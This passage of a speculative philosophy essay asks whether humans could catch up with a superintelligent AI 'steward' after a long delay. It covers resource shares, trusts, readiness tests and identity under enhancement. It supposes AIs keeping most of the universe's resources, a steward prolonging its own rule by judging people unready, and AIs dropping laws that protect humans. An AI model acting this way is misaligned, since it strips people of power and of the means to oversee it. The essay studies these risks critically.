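2. With mature technology, they can give people an excellent life using a tiny fraction of the available matter and energy, so caring a little is enough.
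3. They have their own uses for the rest and keep it.
4. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, whoever uses it.

People's potential to match the leading AIs is then "cut short" by the size of their allotment.

Perfect enhancement technology would not remove this limit. At technological maturity, everyone could turn matter and energy into thought with the same efficiency, so a mind with a billionth of another's resources could do only a billionth of its computation. Humans could hope to catch up once AI stopped improving only if both had the same ceiling, but if Nesov is right, each mind's ceiling depends on the resources it owns.

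Sunlight gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that people receive all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and AIs use the rest of the Sun's output. Shared among eight billion people, the Earth's portion is about 20 megawatts each, roughly 9,000 times what the average person uses today. Nobody would be poor. But the AIs would have about 2.2 billion times as much energy as all of humanity. The effect on capability depends on how much additional computing helps:

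| If capability grows in proportion to | AIs' capability compared with all of humanity's |
|---|---|
| energy | 2.2 billion times |
| the square root of energy | 47,000 times |
| the tenth root of energy | 9 times |

Even if the returns to more computing diminished steeply, people could not reach collective parity with the AIs. They could still match the AIs at tasks where more computing soon stops helping.

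But a small share of the universe could be very large in human terms. Nesov puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. He also notes that signals would take a long time to cross a mind spread over several stars. If this limits the largest practical mind to the resources of one star, each person would need about one star for individual parity. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, or about twelve for everyone now alive. A single galaxy could then be enough for individual parity, at least if the population did not grow much, although the AIs together would still far outmatch humanity. Most of those stars are tens of thousands of light years away, so nobody could use them within the first few centuries. Even so, individual parity would be much more feasible in the long run if humanity were allotted a galaxy rather than a planet.

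In the comments below his essay, Nesov gave his personal estimate that humanity has about a 2% chance of getting a significant part of the reachable universe and a 20% chance of extinction. He put most of the remaining probability on people living comfortably without power. One commenter thought this middle outcome was fragile, because AIs that cared slightly less about people would let them die out, and AIs that cared slightly more would share power with them. Another asked why intelligent beings should always want more resources.

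The AIs Nesov describes care about people only slightly. A benevolent steward, by contrast, might give people whatever they needed to reach parity. But it could still give them few resources if it judged their good by how contented they were, since people can be kept content with little. It might also think other AI minds deserved a share.

### Dividing resources early

The date when resources are divided could matter more than the length of the delay. Unenhanced people have no use for a star, so if the steward allocated resources in the first years according to what each mind could use, people would get enough for houses, food and medicine, and AIs would get nearly everything else. By year 150, the AIs would have built on their share. Enlarging the human share would then mean taking resources from minds that already relied on them, which a benevolent steward might refuse to do. People could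 therefore lose the chance of parity on the day of the division, even if they kept all their skills and laboratories.

No one has to divide the universe so early. Nesov mentions that the expansion of space puts about one galaxy out of reach every few years, so leaving everything beyond the Solar System unclaimed for 200 years would mean losing at most about 100 galaxies, or one in 40 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a moratorium on settlement probes, which would leave that space unclaimed. Nesov would prefer to wait, perhaps for 1,000 years or longer, before anyone creates AI that can develop technology on its own, because until then humanity has no rival on Earth for these resources. Under an AI steward, that rival would already exist during the wait.

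Alternatively, a trustee could hold resources for people until they were able to use them, as is done for a child who inherits a fortune. The trust would have to guarantee a share of the total, because a fixed amount would matter less as the economy grew. Even a large initial share could shrink. If people start with half of all wealth and theirs grows by 3% a year while the AIs' grows by 5%, the human share falls to 13% after 100 years and 2% after 200. Ian Turner raised this problem in the discussion below Kulveit's forum post on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), asking whether AIs would eventually own all the capital if they managed it better than humans did.

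Matthew Barnett had argued in the same discussion that people could live on legally protected property, as retired people live on their savings. He also argued that relative decline need not be a loss. His example was the aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution, though individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off and most other people gained. He added that AIs' gains matter too if AIs have interests that count morally.

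This is a good reply to the assumption that people must suffer when their share of power falls, but it does less to show that parity would remain possible. An aristocrat's grandson could still train as an engineer, start a company and become as rich as any industrialist, because he had the same kind of brain and could borrow the money. A person whose allotment was a billionth of an AI's would have no such way to catch up. People whose relative share had declined could later reach parity only if they could get more resources when they wanted to use them.

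Whether property would protect people depends on who enforces the law. Barnett pointed out that every individual today is far weaker than the rest of society and still relies on the law for protection. Turner asked in reply whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. The comparison with today's law is also weak because the people who enforce it need its protection too, whereas powerful AIs could keep the rules that protect them from one another and drop those that protect humans. A trust for humans would therefore depend largely on the steward's goals. Untouched resources would at least be much easier to verify than entries in the steward's accounts. Astronomers could check with their own telescopes whether anyone had started to enclose a star, because its visible light would dim and the structures around it would emit infrared.

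### Who decides that people are ready?

Suppose a trust exists, and the steward will release the resources and permit enhancement once it judges that people are ready. People who rely on the steward for medicine, government and research will do badly on any test of running these things alone. The steward will therefore extend the delay, and people will rely on it for longer. This can happen even if the steward is honest, because it may be correct that people are less prepared than they were.

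A fixed standard does not solve this. Suppose passing requires 80% of the average person's competence in year one, and average competence then falls by 0.5% a year. The average person would pass easily at first but fail from year 45 onwards. A steward that controlled the schools would also largely determine the results.

Colonial governments used similar reasoning. In a United Nations committee, Iran's delegate recalled that several powers had wanted territories to reach a certain economic, social and educational level before becoming independent, a view Iran had never accepted. On 14 December 1960, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, declaring that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

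The Congo shows both why the Assembly took this view and the risks of acting on it. When Belgium left in June 1960, fewer than 30 Congolese had university degrees, mainly because Belgium had offered so few people higher education. Colonial rule had produced the lack of preparation that could have justified extending it. But the Congo really was unprepared, and soldiers mutinied within a week. A province seceded soon afterwards, and the crisis was still going on when the Assembly voted.

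Cognitive parity differs from independence in several ways. Colonial powers profited from territories mostly taken by force, whereas a benevolent steward would gain nothing from keeping people dependent, and people might have consented to its rule. Colonised peoples already had the same mental abilities as their rulers and were asking for authority over their own affairs, which a government can give up by leaving. People seeking parity would be asking for a new ability, which the steward might have to provide. A badly enhanced person might also endanger everyone else, so a safety test could be justified. Resolution 1514 therefore supports a right to end the steward's rule more than it supports a right to enhancement. It still warns against letting a ruler use the effects of its own rule as a reason to continue it.

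Testing the treatment rather than the population would solve part of the problem. Regulators judge a new medicine by whether it works and how often it does harm, not by whether the country is mature enough for it. Similarly, a steward could be required to show human researchers that a procedure was too dangerous before refusing a volunteer. Screening individual volunteers, for example for a history of violence, would address some of the security concerns without making everyone wait until the average person was ready.

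An entitlement that took effect on a set date would shift the burden further. From that date, every adult would have the right to seek enhancement and to draw on the resources held in trust, whether or not the steward thought her ready. Decolonisation offers a precedent. In 1949, the UN General Assembly decided that Italian Somaliland would become independent after ten years under Italian administration, and the territory became independent in 1960. Italy had to prepare it by the deadline and could not extend its rule by reporting slow progress. Goertzel's AI Nanny also has a deadline, but it gives people no entitlement.

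A date chosen in advance may turn out to be too early. If no safe procedure existed by then, people would be unwise to use their right, but they could wait without losing it. The greater danger is that a few would use it recklessly. People could reduce this danger by agreeing on safety criteria before the delay, while they still had the trained judgement to write them. They would need to be able to check the criteria themselves, and the criteria should not become stricter merely because the steward had improved.

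Fixing criteria in advance, though, makes it harder to use what researchers learn during the wait, and that learning is the reason for waiting. A rule written in year one might permit a treatment later found to be harmful, or require a test that had become useless. One compromise would let the steward relax the criteria on its own but tighten them only with the agreement of a panel of people chosen by lot, who could hear from researchers independent of the steward. The panel would still need to understand the evidence, so society would have to keep training some people to judge it without the steward's help.

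## Would parity reached late still be worth having?

Suppose the date for claiming enhancement arrives, people have the resources, the treatment works, and in year 150 some of them can think as well as the steward. They could still be disappointed, because the steward may already have made the important decisions. The people who reach parity may also have little in common with those who set out to reach it.

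### Arriving after the decisions

The novelist Iain M. Banks described a society much like the one these people would be leaving. In his Culture, people live in perfect health for about 400 years while vastly more intelligent Minds run their cities and ships. Yudkowsky argues in *Amputation of Destiny* that the Minds have taken the role of main character from the humans. He compares the humans to the children in C. S. Lewis's first Narnia book, who fight the White Witch although the lion Aslan defeats her and doesn't obviously need their help.

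Yudkowsky thinks the Culture's people should grow into Minds themselves, at a pace that makes for a good life, so he does not object to superior minds as such. Existing people could then decide what sort of galaxy to create and who should live in it. Late parity would fit this plan if the steward left those decisions open. If the steward had already made them, people would reach parity too late to play a central part in shaping the galaxy.

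How much people would miss by reaching parity late depends on the kind of question. Some questions come up only once, such as who owns the stars and whether to create new kinds of conscious beings. Others come up again in every generation, such as how to bring up children. Suppose that every 30 years the steward settles half of the one-time questions still open. People who reach parity in year 150 would find only 3% of them left. If the steward made a fifth of its decisions provisional, the share still open to them would rise to about 23%, the same share they would have found in year 65 if every decision were final.

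Thomas Jefferson proposed something similar for human governments when he wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because one generation has no right to bind the next. Madison replied that property rights would lapse along with the laws and that violent struggles might follow. A steward could keep the peace during such a review, but it could not easily reverse a decision to create billions of conscious minds.

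People who equaled the steward might still feel unnecessary, even if there were questions left to settle. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the paid work, from "deep redundancy", in which they do almost everything better, including the things people do to improve themselves. For example, tiny robots could exercise people's muscles while they slept. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must actually produce something of value. Deeply redundant people could not meet this condition. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough.

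Parity would remove part of the problem, because the steward would no longer do everything better. A surgeon who had reached parity would be in much the same position as a surgeon in a large city today. If the city surgeon stays home, a colleague operates and the patient does just as well, but few people would call her work meaningless. If a meaningful life requires doing what nobody else would have done, many lives today already lack meaning. Reaching parity early would not help much either, since people who did so would also have equals who could replace them.

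A steward might try to preserve a role for people by leaving some problems unsolved. Udell, in *David Udell's Shortform*, objects that this defeats the purpose, because a discovery is hardly pioneering if an AI had to avoid spoiling it, and a rescue is hardly benevolent if the rescuer asked for the danger to remain. The objection is convincing for puzzles and dangers but less so for decisions about how people should live together, because those who decide are not always trying to find an answer that the steward already has. For example, a couple naming their child still make a real choice, even if a machine could predict it.

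The legal scholar Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, welcomes the end of paid work but worries that automating everything else could turn people into "moral patients", who receive well-being but no longer bring about change. People might stay useful by fusing with machines to become cyborgs, but Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people pursue games and other activities with fairly low stakes. Pitts lists Danaher's reasons for rejecting the cyborg option in a review also titled *Automation and Utopia*. It would probably preserve the worst features of employment, increase dependence on machines and disrupt humanist values, and the technology would do little for human well-being in the near future.

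Two of these reasons become much weaker after a long delay. If the steward provides for everyone, nobody has to buy an implant to keep a job, and after 150 years the technology should be much better. Dependence on machines would remain a problem. In FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, Danaher also shows more sympathy for a different kind of cyborg, such as Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist who perceives colours as sound through an antenna implanted in his skull. Harbisson is exploring a new way to experience the world, not competing with machines, so he would lose little if machines had done it first.

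Late parity could also recreate the problem among humans. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that at least one person would want to become a Mind as fast as possible, and that she could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. The commenter thought it would be an odd moral position to hold her back until the others were ready. If people reach parity decades apart, the first to reach it may settle the questions the steward left open.

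### Would the same person arrive?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement, which takes people far beyond what is now humanly possible. As Danaher explains in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), Agar thinks people's memories of their own lives are crucial to who they are. When the brain remembers a past event, it partly reconstructs it with the mental resources it has now. A radically different brain might therefore be unable to reconstruct memories of its earlier life. Danaher stresses on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Agar claims only that radical enhancement may threaten identity.

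Keeping the memories might not be enough. A review of Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* describes his example from the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people. The victims keep all their memories but have the aliens' values. Someone who expected this to happen to her would find little comfort in knowing that the alien would have her memories.

Danaher's main objection is that enhancement could be gradual, with each stage closely linked to the one before. Agar replies, in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, that people care about Jane Austen's novels because of what they learn from them about human beings, and that they care about distinctively human ways of relating to their families. A future without these things is worth less to them, even if they survive to live it. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* adds that many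 people regard certain relationships as part of who they are, so a change that might alter their feelings about those relationships looks worse to them than to an outsider.

Taking smaller steps does not necessarily reduce the total change. As a great simplification, suppose one number measures how much of a person's character each step preserves. Ten steps that each preserve 95% leave about 60% of it, and a hundred steps that each preserve 99.5% leave about 61%. Susan Schneider raises a related problem in *Artificial You* (2019). If a person is the pattern of her mind, too much change in that pattern ends her life, and it is hard to set a limit that isn't arbitrary.

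Whether small steps help therefore depends on what matters in survival. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, from continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of such connections. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being four, but she remembers being 40, and at 40 she remembered being ten. Gradual enhancement can preserve continuity over any distance, but it cannot guarantee many direct connections between the first stage and the last, which are what Agar seems to want. Small steps do have a practical advantage, since a person can stop if she dislikes how she is changing.

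Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, thinks the case for survival is strongest if a person:

- gains abilities without losing old ones
- changes gradually
- chooses each step freely and competently
- can still use her old abilities from time to time
- keeps her memories and many of her basic desires
- keeps many of her relationships
- can see the change as part of her life story.

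He does not think every condition has to hold. As in his paper with Ord, he compares enhancement to growing up. An adult remembers nothing of being a baby and has lost some abilities, such as learning a language without an accent. He argues that any standard of identity strict enough to rule out radical enhancement would probably rule out growing up too.

This is a strong reply, but growing up ends after about 20 years, and adults then have decades to live as the people they have become. Someone keeping pace with an AI that never stops improving would have no such period, and a delay could even make the change easier for her.

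In the earlier example in which AI stops improving after 30 years, a person must become about 20 times as capable to match it, a change of 3 on the logarithmic scale. People who keep pace from the start must make the whole change in those 30 years, while people who wait until the AI has stopped can spread it over 200 years, doubling their ability once every 46 years, and then stay as they are.

If the AI never stops improving, delay does make the change harder. In the version without a ceiling, people wait 50 years and then improve by 0.15 a year until they catch up in year 150. By then both they and those who started at once have changed by 15, which makes them about three million times as capable as they were. But the early starters were the AI's equals throughout, even when they had hardly changed, while the late starters have to change by the full 15 before they become its equals, and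 have to do it 1.5 times as fast. Delay forces people to change faster only if the AI is still improving or they are in a hurry to catch up.

A long delay most directly threatens Bostrom's condition of competent choice, because people may no longer be able to judge what they are choosing. It could also make enhancement fit poorly with their life stories, unless their culture had always treated the delay as a stage to be outgrown. But a whole community that waited could change together, so its members would be more likely to keep their friends than pioneers who enhanced themselves before everyone else.

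Waiting might also threaten identity. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Walter Glannon's argument that people should not want to live for 200 years or more because memories and plans could not connect the beginning of such a life with its end. If Glannon is right, someone who lived through Goertzel's entire 200-year term would not be the person who agreed to it, even without enhancement. Bostrom replies that old people often remember their early adulthood quite well, that he can imagine projects lasting hundreds of years, and that better memory would remove much of the problem.

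People born enhanced do not face this problem. A child whose parents selected her as an embryo never had an earlier, weaker mind to lose. If enhancement came only through births, humanity could reach parity without transforming anyone, but nobody alive at the start would reach it.

### What ants could ask for

People who have never come close to parity may also not know what they lack. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines ants that have somehow got humans to serve them. The humans in his scenarios do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it. People usually think of aligning AI with humanity in the same way.

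Conitzer tells the story as seven short memoirs by the ants' human servants. In one, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the ants. The ants cannot conceive of an anteater farm. The table lists the other six. He assumes that nobody enhances anyone's mind, so its last column extends his scenarios to a question he sets aside.

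| What the humans may do | What happens | Would they make the ants more intelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges | Colonies collapse from disease, and the humans never study why | No, since ants have no such task |
| Study freely, but help only as before | The humans identify a deadly fungus but do not fight it | No |
| Inform the ants, but not act | The humans cannot explain infection | They could offer, but no ant would understand |
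| Act in ways the ants would recognise | The humans lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal | No |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill and its surroundings unchanged | The humans settle other planets to protect the ants, who stay on Earth | No, if the rule also protects the ants' minds |
| Whatever a council thinks the ants would want if they understood | Some ants travel at close to the speed of light | Only if the council thinks they would want it |

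A steward could fail people in similar ways. If it served only goals they could already conceive, it might cure every known disease but never mention a form of understanding they had no concept of. A rule that treated human nature as sacred would protect people from unwanted changes, but it would also prevent parity.

Unlike ants, people have a concept of intelligence, so they can ask for more of it without knowing what it would be like. A woman can leave her niece "everything I own" without knowing what is in the attic, and people could ask a steward in year one to help them understand whatever it comes to understand. The request might be too vague for the steward to carry out well. Conitzer also doubts that ordinary human brains can learn everything of significance, and mentions that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

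The seventh memoir ends with the problem of working out what ants would want if they understood physics, since ants that understood physics would no longer be ants. Enhancement would make this partly a practical question. A steward could enhance a willing volunteer in small steps and ask her what she wants, instead of guessing what an enhanced person would say. Her answer would be better evidence if she still remembered and cared about her old life, so the steps that help preserve her identity would also make her answer more reliable.

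Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage who has climbed the ridge comes down and describes plains, forests and a sea. He suggests that land so vast probably contains something of great value. Similarly, Bostrom thinks it would be surprising if the small range of lives open to people with human abilities already included all the best ones. He also compares people today to children who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love.

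Both comparisons give people a reason to explore, but not to assume that they will like what they find, because a wider range of possibilities can include more bad ones as well as more good ones. People today share this blindness, so delay is not its main cause. A long delay could worsen it, though, if people adapted their wishes to what the steward offered or stopped teaching the ideas that let them ask for more.

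### Goods that can wait

Some benefits of greater intelligence, most clearly status, depend on how a person compares with others. Bostrom considers what value remains without these benefits or any practical rewards. He imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints. He expects the most gifted musicians among them would work at least as hard to improve as the least gifted, though improvement would bring them neither money nor fame. A hundred dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but he sees no similar decline in the value of additional ability. He therefore thinks additional ability would probably still be valuable beyond the top of the present human range.

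Nobody has run this experiment, and Bostrom's evidence is largely his own impression of people he has observed. He also points out that gifted people may be gifted partly because they always wanted to improve, which would make their enthusiasm weaker evidence that ability is valuable. His argument makes it plausible that understanding is worth having for its own sake, but it does not show how much understanding would justify a risky operation.

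His sketch of an enhanced life helps show what a latecomer would still get. At 170, a woman has invented new art forms, talks with friends in a language far more expressive than English, and plays a game that stretches her mind to its limit. She also helps run a large organisation that reduces the suffering of wild animals, and she once campaigned for political prisoners. Under a benevolent steward, there might be no prisoners or animals left who needed her help, but she would still have her art, her friends and her game.

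| Benefit | What it depends on | If parity comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and new kinds of experience | Her own ability | She still gets them, after years without them |
| Projects that last for centuries | Her ability and lifespan | Possible if worthwhile projects remain |
| Status | Her rank among other people | Lasts until others catch up |
| Checking the steward | The gap between her and the steward | Possible for new decisions, and useful for old ones that people can still reverse |
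| Being the first to discover something | Her ability and when she arrives | Possible only for what nobody has found |
| A part in founding decisions | When she arrives, and whether she has a say | Possible only for what the steward has left open |

Bostrom assumes that enhanced people would live among others like themselves, in a society with opportunities broadly similar to today's. People who reached parity late would have such peers if enough others chose it too, but their opportunities would depend on how much the steward had left for them to do.

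People who died during the wait would get none of these benefits. For those who lived, the benefits least reduced by a delay are mostly the ones that don't require parity. A person can find music just as beautiful even if a steward hears more in it, and a physicist can enjoy understanding a theory even if someone else understands it better. These benefits depend on how far a person's own ability rises, whereas checking the steward's most difficult decisions requires her to come close to the steward's own ability.

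A society could postpone parity and still get some of what makes it attractive sooner. If the steward were 150 times as capable as an ordinary person, four doublings would make people 16 times as capable as they are now. At ten years per doubling, this would take 40 years and give them many experiences that no human has had. The steward would still be about nine times as capable as any of them, which should reassure those who want a delay for the sake of security.
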